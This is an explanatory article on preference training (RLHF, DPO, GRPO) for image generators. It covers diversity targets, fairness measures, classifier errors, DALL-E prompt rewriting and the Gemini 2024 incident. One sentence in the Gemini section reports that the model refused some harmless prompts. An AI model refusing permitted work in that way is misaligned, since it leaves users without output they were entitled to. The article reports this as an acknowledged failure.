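# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for diverse generated outputs, and its limits

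## How human preferences train an image generator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generative model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and further training shifts the first model towards outputs that the second predicts people will favour. Christiano and colleagues used the method on simulated robots in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), and estimated that 5,000 human labels took about five hours of work and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Developers of language models adopted it afterwards, and since 2023 researchers have used it on text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt such as "a doctor" into a picture.

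People often generate many images from one prompt, to choose among them or to use them together, so it matters how the images differ. But RLHF was developed around judging which of two outputs is better, and much of its trouble with variety comes from that.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a generator already trained on a large collection of captioned images. For each prompt, the generator defines a probability distribution over all possible images, and it makes a picture by sampling from that distribution. Papers on reinforcement learning call the generator the policy. The developers keep a frozen copy, called the reference model, so they can later measure how far training has moved the generator from its starting point.

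They then generate several images for one prompt and show them to raters. The feedback may be a thumbs up or down, a ranking or a rating. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used ratings from 1 to 4, with nine people rating each image. The standard mathematics assumes the simplest comparison, in which a rater sees two images for the same prompt and picks the better one.

From these choices the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes an image and its prompt and returns a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the numbers to the choices:

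P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A's chance rises to 73% if its score is 1 point higher and 88% if it is 2 points higher. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every image's score would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the image the rater chose. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen image scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, and the correction is larger in the second case.

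The formula assumes that all raters judge images on one shared scale, with random error. That is a substantial assumption, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that the inferred preferences can be poor where people's errors are systematic. Once fitted, the reward model replaces the raters. It can score millions of new images that no person has seen, and it scores them one at a time.

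### Training the generator on the score

The last stage changes the generator itself. Training maximizes

average of r(x, c) over the generator's images − β × KL(generator ‖ reference model)

where c is the prompt and x an image that the generator draws for it. The first term pushes towards high scores. The second is the KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator has moved from the reference model. To compute it, one draws images from the generator, takes for each the logarithm of its present probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and averages. An image whose probability has not changed contributes zero; one that has become twice as likely contributes 0.69. The weight β sets the price of moving, and a smaller β lets training move further.

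The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) argued in *DPOK*, an early application to image models, that training on the reward alone risks overfitting to it and losing skill the original generator had. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, lists three practical drawbacks of the pipeline: the reinforcement learning stage is unstable, every update requires fresh samples, and there are several large models to train and keep in memory.

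Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids much of this work by training the generator directly on the same pairwise comparisons, without a separate reward model. The penalized objective has a known solution (the reference model's probabilities, reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by β), and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how to solve it for the reward. An image's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the generator and under the reference model, plus a constant that is the same for every image of the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss containing only the generator, the reference model and the raters' pairs. Training on this loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the reference model as the baseline for both. On language models, the original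 paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no tuning.

### An image as a chain of decisions

All of this requires computing how probable an image is. The equivalent calculation for text is easy with a language model, which assigns a probability to each word in turn, but most image generators work differently.

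A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. In its original training, developers add random noise to real images in growing amounts and train a network to remove it. At each step of generation, the network predicts a slightly cleaner image, and the sampler draws the next image from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on that prediction. The picture's total probability cannot feasibly be computed, because it is a sum over the countless paths through the noise that could have produced it, but the probability of a single step follows directly from the Gaussian formula.

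Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, built their method, DDPO, on that difference. They treated generation as a sequence of decisions. Each decision takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and produces the next, cleaner image. The reward is zero until the end, when a reward function scores the finished picture. The basic reinforcement learning method for such problems generates some pictures, then adjusts the network so that every step that led to a picture becomes more probable in proportion to that picture's score. The reward function can be anything that returns a number. Black and colleagues trained one model to make pictures whose files compress well, and another on an aesthetic score that other researchers had fitted to 176,000 human ratings.

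DPOK appeared in the same month and used the same construction, with an existing reward model trained on human assessments of images. Fan and colleagues also added the KL penalty, which DDPO's objective lacked. Because the probability of the finished picture cannot be computed, they penalized the divergence at each denoising step and added up the steps. They proved that this sum is never smaller than the divergence between the distributions of finished pictures, so a generator that stays close to the original model at each step also stays close in its final output.

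Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models in 2024 as Diffusion-DPO. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), they replaced the loss on whole denoising paths with a bound that needs only one step at a time. Training adds noise to both the preferred and the rejected picture and has the network predict that noise. The loss falls when the network's accuracy relative to the reference model improves more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one.

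Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the path from noise to picture is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. This is efficient for users, but reinforcement learning needs to try alternatives to find out which score better. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds noise at every step and adjusts the direction of each step to keep the overall distribution of images at each stage unchanged. Too little noise slowed learning, while too much spoiled the images until the reward fell to zero and training failed. Training on rougher images, made in 10 steps instead of 40, was more than four times faster and did not lower the final reward. The trained model still uses all 40 steps when generating images for users.

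### One update on four images

The GRPO in that method's name stands for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models that do mathematics. Some prompts are harder than others, so to judge an image, the trainer has to compare its score with the score expected for its prompt. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional network to estimate that expected score. GRPO instead generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's score with the group's average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves the memory the extra network would occupy. GRPO also needs more samples per prompt, and Liu and colleagues used groups of 24.

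As a small example, suppose the generator draws four images for "a doctor" and the reward model scores them 9, 3, 3 and 1. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3. Each image's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

| Image | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a man in a bright ward | 9 | +5 | +1.67 |
| B: a woman at a desk | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
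| C: a man at a desk | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| D: a man, out of focus | 1 | −3 | −1.00 |

The update makes the steps that led to A more probable and the steps that led to B, C and D less probable, with the largest reduction for D. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that every step on an image's path carries the same advantage, because the reward model scores only the finished image and cannot measure each step's contribution. Two mechanisms keep the change small. The algorithm tracks the ratio between each step's new and old probability, and once that ratio has passed a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective. The KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model throughout training. Liu and colleagues set β at 0.01 when the reward came from a model of human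 preferences, and at 0.04 when it came from automatic checks of object counts or lettering. The generator then draws a new group and the cycle repeats.

The advantage calculation treats images B and C identically, even though B is the only picture of a woman in the group, because it uses only the images' scores and not what they depict. If all four had been near-copies of A with a score of 9, every advantage would have been zero and the reward would not have changed the generator.

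None of this depends on where the score comes from, so a developer who wants variety can choose a source that rewards it. A recent survey, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), even regards rule checks and automated evaluators as the more natural source of reward for diffusion models. With the usual rewards, for quality and for fidelity to the prompt, the group serves only as a standard of comparison for its members.

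### A hundred doctors

Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, measured a gender imbalance that this way of judging can miss. They generated 100 images each for the prompts "doctor" and "engineer" with SDXL, a widely used open model that Stability AI released in 2023. Six of the doctor images and none of the engineer images showed women. These counts are of perceived gender, which is what a viewer or a classifier reads from the picture, since the people pictured do not exist.

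A sample of 100 images gives only a rough estimate of the true shares. Six in 100 is compatible with a long-run share of about 2% to 13%, and none in 100 with a share of up to nearly 4%. The skew is large anywhere in these ranges, but it was measured in SDXL, and later models may not share it. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was already close to an even split by perceived gender when they pooled its images over 200 occupations. Images for a single prompt could still be heavily skewed. Of the model's 16 images for "underwriter", a classifier labelled 12 as women, 11 as White and none as Black or East Asian.

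Any one of the 94 remaining doctors may be an excellent picture that fits the prompt, and a generator with a perfectly even split would still produce a man half the time, so there is nothing to correct in the individual image. The skew appears only when the images are counted, which is why Li and colleagues describe such biases as existing at the level of the population, and why Onoda and colleagues call diversity "a property of a set of samples". Li and colleagues contrast this with a language model asked "what is the gender of doctors?", where a single biased reply is enough to show the fault.

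Pairwise comparison gives raters little opportunity to correct a gender imbalance. If 6% of a generator's doctors are women, two doctors drawn at random will both be men 88% of the time, and the rater's choice between them can carry no information about gender. For "engineer" the figure may be close to 100%. In the remaining pairs, the rater can prefer the woman's picture or the man's, but can't ask for about half of each. Suppose that raters always choose the woman to correct the imbalance. The reward model will then score pictures of women higher, however many the generator already produces, and the reward term will keep pushing their share up even after it reaches half. The KL penalty pulls the share back towards the original 6%. The final share depends on β and the size of the score gap, so an even split would be the result of luck or tuning. Li and colleagues responded by asking raters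 to judge whole sets of images.

Automatic scores can also miss a loss of variety that has nothing to do with gender. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a reward model of human preferences without the KL penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. Yet all five automatic quality and preference scores they reported were higher than the original model's. Each score rates one image at a time, so a hundred copies of a good picture score as well as a hundred different good pictures. Liu and colleagues showed the collapse in side-by-side sample images but did not quantify it. With the penalty, the reward was almost as high (23.31, compared with 23.41 without it and 21.72 before training), and the images stayed varied.

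### Two meanings of variety

The doctors and the single style are different failures, but researchers use the word "diversity" for the absence of either. In an example from Li and colleagues, a set of white male doctors with different hairstyles, camera angles, lighting and backgrounds is more diverse than one middle-aged doctor repeated in the same pose, but no fairer. The reverse also happens. Fifty men and fifty women who all stand with folded arms before the same grey wall are evenly split by gender but otherwise monotonous.

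General variety means that the images in a set differ in pose, style, colour, layout or anything else the prompt leaves open, without anyone having to list the alternatives beforehand. For example, a user might want a dozen distinct options for a book cover. Image models have long had a crude control for this, the guidance setting, which trades variety against image quality. Li and colleagues note that work of this kind treats diversity as a generic quantity without singling out race or gender.

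Specifying the composition of a set of outputs is a more exact demand. Someone defines the kinds of output to include, which researchers call modes, and decides what share of the set each should have. For example, half the doctors might be perceived as women, or five perceived racial groups might appear in equal parts. The modes need not be demographic. Onoda and colleagues used seven colour categories in one experiment, which they computed directly from the pixels. But their method needs a score for every mode, and they state that it does not increase diversity where no one has defined the modes in advance.

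## Deciding what a varied set should contain and measuring it

The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify how many of a hundred generated doctors should be women, so anyone who wants a particular mix has to choose one. Researchers and companies have used equal shares for every category, the shares among real doctors, and the shares in a whole population. Others set no shares and want only general variety.

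### Candidate targets

Equal shares are a common target in research. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) measured generators against a 1:1 ratio of men to women, and Onoda and colleagues aimed for one fifth from each of five perceived racial groups. The target needs no statistics, works the same way for every occupation, and doesn't reproduce an existing imbalance in the images. It also suits small sets. Onoda and colleagues proved that, if every category matters equally, equal shares maximize the expected number of categories in a set of two or more images.

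The weakness of equal shares is that they change with the list of groups, even when nobody's view of fairness has changed. Onoda and colleagues' five groups (White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino) get 20% each. Li and colleagues also listed Middle Eastern people, so each of their six groups would get 17%. FairFace, a widely used face classifier, has seven groups because it separates East Asian from Southeast Asian faces. Equal shares over those seven would give White people 14% and the two Asian groups 29% between them.

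A second candidate is the actual make-up of the occupation. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) judges the accuracy of pictures from the generators DALL·E 3 and Ideogram against regional occupational statistics. The case for this target is that a set of pictures then gives a fair idea of who does the job. A generator that shows a smaller share of women than the profession employs is exaggerating an imbalance, which is hard to defend on any view. According to *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), earlier studies found that image generators drew surgeons and physicians as White men far more often than workforce figures would justify.

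But a set that matches the workforce also reproduces the effects of whatever kept people out of it. Workforce figures differ between countries and go out of date, and many prompts, such as those for a successful person or a genius, have no matching figures. *Rendering misrepresentation*, from the American think tank Brookings, tested DALL·E with 20 images of "a successful person", found that they were not diverse in the aggregate, and argued that such a collection should be. Midjourney and DALL·E draw geniuses mostly as men, according to research cited in *Generating the Modal Worker*.

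Population shares avoid that gap, since they apply to any prompt about a person. If the shares come from the user's country, the pictures resemble the people around the user. But the system then has to know the location of the user, or of the audience, which may be different. Small groups also remain hard to find, since one that makes up 2% of a country would appear in only 28% of 16-image sets. World population shares remove the need for a location by giving every user the same target, but the result may look like no real place. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) acknowledges the same problem with the system's default, which might not match the make-up of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

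The last option is to set no target shares and aim for general variety. Developers then don't have to sort faces into racial groups, but they can't tell whether an imbalance has gone away. The prompt doesn't determine which of these targets to use, so someone has to choose, and people disagree about who that should be.

### How the target changes an audit's verdict

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* generated 50 images for each of 30 professions with DALL-E 3, Emu, Stable Cascade and SDXL. For "doctor", SDXL and Stable Cascade produced only men, and Emu 88% men. No model came close enough to 1:1 overall for the study to rank it above the others. (Fifty images without a woman are compatible with a long-run share of up to about 7%, so the SDXL result doesn't contradict the 6% that Li and colleagues counted.)

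Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared several generations of Stable Diffusion with GPT-image-1, a later OpenAI model, on five occupations. The Stable Diffusion models drew men in 84.5% of the images and GPT-image-1 in 68.5%. The comparison is preliminary because it used only 20 GPT-image-1 images per occupation, all from one wording of the prompt. GPT-image-1's share of men in any single occupation is therefore uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

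The result for nurses shows how much depends on the target. GPT-image-1 drew men in 35% of its pictures, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* rates this as better than the 40–42% of three Stable Diffusion models. That ranking makes sense if the target is the share of men among working nurses, which is well below 35% in most countries. Measured against an even split, the order reverses, since 42% is closer to half. (The differences are in any case smaller than the sampling error.)

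Researchers who audit commercial systems also can't see what happens between the user's prompt and the image model. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Some of its 51,300 images come from prompts that name a sex, a demographic group and an occupation, and others come from prompts that leave one of these out, to find each system's default. The researchers ran the open models themselves but queried the commercial ones as deployed, so their figures for the commercial ones describe the whole product, including any rewriting of the prompt before it reaches the image model.

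### Which prompts call for variety

If a user types "a Black teacher in a classroom", the set should contain Black teachers, so no target composition for race applies. Many other prompts don't name an attribute but still leave little room for variation. Li and colleagues give the example of "the president of the United States in the 1800s". All of those presidents were white men, so an even split by race or gender would misrepresent them.

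Without the date, the prompt becomes harder. Li and colleagues point out that people may disagree about "the president of the United States". Nobody should assume that the leader of a free democracy has to be a man, but no woman has held the office, so a picture of a female president could also count as a misrepresentation of fact. They excluded such prompts from their work. Onoda and colleagues similarly consider equal shares suitable for occupations but not for prompts whose context implies a particular group. A company that offers an image generator to the public can't choose its prompts as researchers can, so it has to decide how to handle the difficult ones.

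### DALL-E and the rewritten prompt

In 2022, OpenAI decided that DALL-E 2's pictures of people should "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for this, which OpenAI applied at the system level whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The announcement did not explain how the technique worked.

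Users worked out from the images that DALL-E 2 was adding words to their prompts. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research had entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", which suggested that the system had added the word to the end of his prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that it did modify "underspecified" prompts, adding a race and a gender with weights based on the world's population. The technique therefore changed the prompt, and neither account describes it as RLHF or as retraining the image model.

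The only result OpenAI published was that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. A twelvefold rise could be from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, and neither would show that the mix of people in the images matched the world's population. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that OpenAI's secrecy made it hard for the public to judge the model, and Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a "sticking plaster" that did not address the social cause.

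OpenAI had also intervened earlier, in the training data. When it filtered out sexual and violent images, it noticed that the resulting models sometimes drew fewer women than models trained on the full collection. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a separate correction for this. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that this happened because women appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images that the filter removed.

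In 2023, ChatGPT rewrote vague requests into detailed prompts for the image model DALL-E 3. An early version had mainly produced people who appeared white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to specify more diverse people. (The direction of a skew, here toward women, depends on the prompts.) In early versions, the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes or human features to things that weren't human. OpenAI scored several versions on an internal test of whether the rewritten prompts came out as intended. Tuned instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting by another language model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing trade-offs that included speed.

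### Gemini in February 2024

A rule that adds variety whenever a prompt names no race or gender would also apply to a request for presidents of the 1800s. Google's Gemini app had this kind of problem. Users who requested Nazi-era German soldiers received racially diverse ones, and requests for figures like the Founding Fathers of the United States also produced non-white people, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating people about three weeks after launching the feature.

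Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature, which used its image model Imagen 2, to show a range of people, but the tuning did not account for cases that clearly should not show a range. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant rewriting prompts, training the model further or something else, and he did not mention RLHF.

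He still defended the aim, arguing that Gemini has users all over the world and that someone who requests football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. He also said that a prompt should get an accurate response if it names a type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or places people in a particular cultural or historical context. Few of Google's critics would have disagreed with either point. The system had no reliable way to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and a better target composition would not have provided one.

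### Measuring the distance from a target

Once there is a target, simple arithmetic shows how far a set is from it. For example, Li and colleagues counted 94 men and 6 women among the doctors SDXL generated, while a target of equal shares would be 50 men and 50 women.

Onoda and colleagues use a measure called the Fairness Score:

F = 1 − Σ|p_d − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D))

D is the number of categories and p_d is the share of images in category d. The share of men is 0.44 above the target of 0.5 and the share of women is 0.44 below it, so the sum is 0.88. With two categories the denominator is 1, so F is 0.12. Half the sum, 0.44, is the share of images that would have to change category to reach an even split. The denominator scales the sum so that, for any number of categories, F is 0 when every image falls into one category and 1 when the shares are equal.

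Li and colleagues use the L2 discrepancy, which is the square root of the summed squared differences from the target. Here that is √(0.44² + 0.44²) = 0.62, and a perfect match would give 0. They add up the classifier's probabilities rather than its final labels, so an image rated 60% likely to show a woman counts as 0.6 of a woman. The largest possible value is 0.71 for two categories and 0.91 for six, so gender and race figures aren't directly comparable. On Li and colleagues' 100 neutral test prompts, the original SDXL scored 0.417 for gender and 0.666 for race. The gender score is roughly what an 80/20 split would give.

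The L2 formula accepts any target. If 40% of a country's doctors are women, the same 94 men and 6 women are 0.48 from the occupational target and 0.62 from the even one, so switching to the occupational target improves the generator's score even though the pictures are the same.

Coverage is the chance that a category appears in a set at least once. If a generator draws a woman with probability q, the chance that M independent images include no woman is (1 − q)^M, so coverage is 1 − (1 − q)^M. For the doctors, q is 0.06, so a set of 16 has coverage of 1 − 0.94^16, or about 63%, and more than a third of such sets would contain no woman.

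| Men / women | Fairness Score | L2 discrepancy | Chance of a woman in 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 / 6 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 63% |
| 70 / 30 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 99.7% |
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 0 | over 99.9% |

Coverage rises most when a rare category becomes more common. Raising the share of women from 6% to 12% would lift coverage from 63% to 87%, while going from 30% to 50% would add almost nothing. A 30% share is therefore enough if the goal is for a user to see at least one woman, but not if the goal is an even split.

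### Pools, batches and combinations

Researchers often pool the images from many prompts before they compute a score, which can hide a lack of variety within each prompt. If a generator draws only men for a hundred occupations and only women for another hundred, its pooled Fairness Score is a perfect 1 even though it scores 0 on every individual prompt.

FLUX.1-dev comes close to this. Onoda and colleagues generated 16 images for each of 200 occupations with the original model, and 65% of the people appeared to be men. If every occupation had the same 65/35 split, nearly every batch of 16 would include both genders. Only 52% of the batches did, and the rest showed a single gender.

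Scoring each prompt separately makes the scores depend partly on chance. A generator that depicts men and women with equal probability will seldom produce eight of each in a batch of 16 images, and its Fairness Score on batches of that size averages only about 0.80. A score of 0.80 on a single batch is therefore no evidence of bias.

Chance also limits coverage, because the generator draws each image independently. With five equally likely categories, any one of them is absent from a 16-image batch with probability 0.8^16, or 2.8%, and about 86% of batches contain all five. Crossing the five racial groups with two genders gives ten combinations. If each has a 10% share, it is absent with probability 0.9^16, or 18.5%. The average batch then lacks almost two of the ten, and only 7% of batches contain them all. A batch would need 44 images to have a 90% chance of containing every combination.

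These figures are the highest that independent sampling allows, so they are the fair standard for a real generator. The original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed all five groups in 9% of its batches, and the fair comparison is with 86% rather than 100%.

The ten combinations matter because a set can be balanced on each attribute and still be skewed. For example, a set of fifty White men and fifty Black women is evenly split by gender and between two racial groups, but it contains no Black men or White women.

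Everything above concerns neutral prompts and would not have exposed Gemini's errors. Two other tests come closer. Li and colleagues also used prompts that name a gender or a race, and a classifier confirmed the named attribute in 99.8% of the original SDXL's images. Onoda and colleagues ran 80 prompts that mention no people, to check whether a model adds them, and found a visible person in 2.2% of the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images. A developer can repeat both tests after training to see whether the results change. Neither test covers prompts such as one for the Founding Fathers, where the context implies an appearance that the prompt doesn't name.

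### Measuring variety without a target

General variety needs a measure that works without a list of categories, and most such measures compare the images in a set with one another. In the Vendi Score, a popular one that Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, an encoder (a network trained on images) first turns each picture into a list of numbers. The similarity of every pair of pictures goes into a table with n rows and n columns, where n is the number of images. One divides the table by n, finds its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1, and computes

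Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The result can be read as the effective number of different images, from 1 when all the images are identical to n when no two have anything in common. If an encoder gave all men one representation and all women a completely dissimilar one, the eigenvalues for SDXL's doctors would be 0.94 and 0.06, and the score would be 1.25, compared with 2 for an even split.

Real encoders respond to much more than gender. Ninety-four men in ninety-four different rooms could score well, and you couldn't tell from the score alone whether the people or the rooms had varied. The choice of encoder can also determine whether a loss of variety is visible. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, tracked image generators during preference training. Entropy and variance hardly changed in the compressed representation in which these models compose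 a picture, but variety fell in the features that a preference reward model extracts from the finished pictures.

One reason is that the sampler adds a fixed amount of noise at each step, so the entropy of a single step stays the same whatever the generator learns. Another is that the compressed representation mostly holds low-level detail. Tan and colleagues point out that slightly larger eyes in a portrait change the representation noticeably, though the picture would look almost the same to a viewer.

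Human judges also have trouble assessing general variety. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of image sets and asked which set was more diverse, having fixed the right answer beforehand. The judges could choose the left set, the right set, "equally diverse" or "unable to answer". When the question didn't say which attribute to look at, they were right 30% of the time for sets of four images and 27% for sets of eight, no better than chance. When the question named the attribute, accuracy rose to 82.5% for sets of four but only 53.3% for sets of eight. Having the judges first count the different values in each set, such as the number of colours among the apples, raised accuracy for sets of eight to 77.9%.

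Using that procedure, Albuquerque and colleagues compared five generators on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as the colour of an apple or the species of a tree. The raters agreed closely with one another, and Google's Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 performed best. Leaving out ties, the Vendi Score matched the raters' choice of set about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to about 80% in the quarter of cases where the raters' counts differed by more than four. The score is therefore useful for spotting a generator that repeats itself, but weak at telling two fairly similar generators apart.

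Counting the distinct values in a set measures coverage, but not each value's share of the set. A set with seven men and one woman has the same count as a set with four of each, because both contain two genders. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that their procedure could measure demographic diversity without classifiers, but their prompts covered food, nature and objects. Even with apples and chairs, the categories weren't always clear. Raters counted only three or four kinds in a set of chairs that the researchers had designed to differ in material, because metal, iron and aluminium looked alike.

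### Errors in the labels

Calculating the shares above requires a label for each image, and at the scale of training, a classifier has to supply those labels. Classifiers agree well on perceived gender. Onoda and colleagues compared two classifiers with CLIP, a general model for matching images and text, on images from FLUX.1-dev. One gave the same gender as CLIP about 98% of the time, and the other did so over 99% of the time.

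Classifiers are much less reliable for race. Onoda and colleagues tested CLIP on 2,500 labelled photographs, 500 for each of their five groups, and it classified 77% correctly. FairFace classified about 80% correctly, but was tested only on the photographs in which it could find a face. CLIP's worst errors were on White faces, 212 of which it labelled as Latino. Such errors can badly distort a fairness measurement. If the same error rates held for generated pictures, CLIP would give a set showing only White people a Fairness Score of 0.33, when the true value is 0.

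The same images can therefore get quite different scores. For the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and five racial groups, the Fairness Score was 0.49 with FairFace's labels, 0.42 with CLIP's and 0.29 with those of a third model that answers yes-or-no questions about each picture. Agreement on individual images was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.37 to 0.45. It was lowest for people whom FairFace labelled Indian or Latino, where all three models agreed on at most 26% of the images. Comparing two generators is safer than relying on a single score, provided the same classifier labels both and neither was trained on that classifier's judgements. Onoda and colleagues reported all three sets of labels for this reason.

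Some images never get a label, such as the many pictures of astronauts that Li and colleagues had to drop because a helmet hid the face. Other images get a wrong label because a classifier with a fixed list has to put everybody in some category. FairFace has a Middle Eastern category, but Onoda and colleagues' list does not, so they discarded that part of FairFace's estimate and spread the remainder over their five groups. A binary gender classifier similarly assigns a person who appears non-binary to one of its two categories. A generator could stop drawing either group, and the scores would not reflect it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, measures skin tone instead of race, which avoids racial labels but does not capture other features that viewers associate with ethnicity.

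Li and colleagues say that their classifier detects "gender appearances" and "ethnic appearances", not identities, which also depend on how people see themselves. This difference can make a label wrong for a photograph of a real person, but not for an image of a generated person, who has no identity of their own. Viewers also pick up stereotypes from what they see, so perceived attributes are reasonable to measure here. But perceptions vary between viewers, and the classifier reflects only some of them.

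Traits that don't show in a face are harder to handle, because a generator can make them visible only by adding a cue, and cues tend to be stereotypical. OpenAI noticed this with DALL-E 3, which had learned strong associations between blindness or deafness and particular objects that "may not be wholly representative". A developer who set a target share for blind people and counted them by such objects would reward the model for producing the stereotype.

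## Why the training objective narrows a model's output

SDXL's images of doctors are 44 percentage points away from an even split. Preference training could close that gap, leave it unchanged or overshoot it. The outcome depends on the raters and the training algorithm, but also on the KL-penalized objective itself. This objective has an exact optimum, so one can calculate what a perfectly trained generator would produce.

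### The best solution

For a single prompt, let π(x) be the probability that the generator produces output x, and π_ref(x) the probability under the reference model. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π_ref(x))

The solution multiplies each output's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other distribution does better, rearrange the formula to get the reward: r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β log Z. If you substitute this into J, the reference model cancels and leaves

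J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so J is highest when the two are equal. The result holds for images as well as text, though only approximately for training methods that penalize each denoising step instead of the finished image.

Z also cancels when one compares two outputs, a and b:

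π*(a)/π*(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Differences in reward therefore have an exponential effect on how often the generator produces each output. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce *a* and *b*, and the reward for *a* is 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the best generator produces *a* 2.7 times as often as *b*. At β = 0.001, it produces *a* more than 10^43 times as often. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting.

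An earlier reading of the same formula was more optimistic. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treated it as Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. Without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, which Korbak and colleagues thought was wrong even if that output was actually the best. They argued that the penalty prevents this collapse and preserves the original model's fluency and diversity.

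Under the Bayesian reading, using a small β such as 0.1 to divide the reward has the same effect as updating ten times on the same evidence, which would make a person far too confident. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their perspective gave little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### From a majority to a near-monopoly

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the formula does when raters disagree. If a share p of raters prefers a to b, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). With this gap, the odds of a against b under the best generator become

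reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose 80% of raters prefer a to b, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the reference model produces a and b equally often. Training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 the odds become 4^10, or about a million to 1, so the generator produces a 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β for language models at 0.01 to 0.1, which gives exponents from 10 to 100. The result also applies to DPO, which has the same optimal solution.

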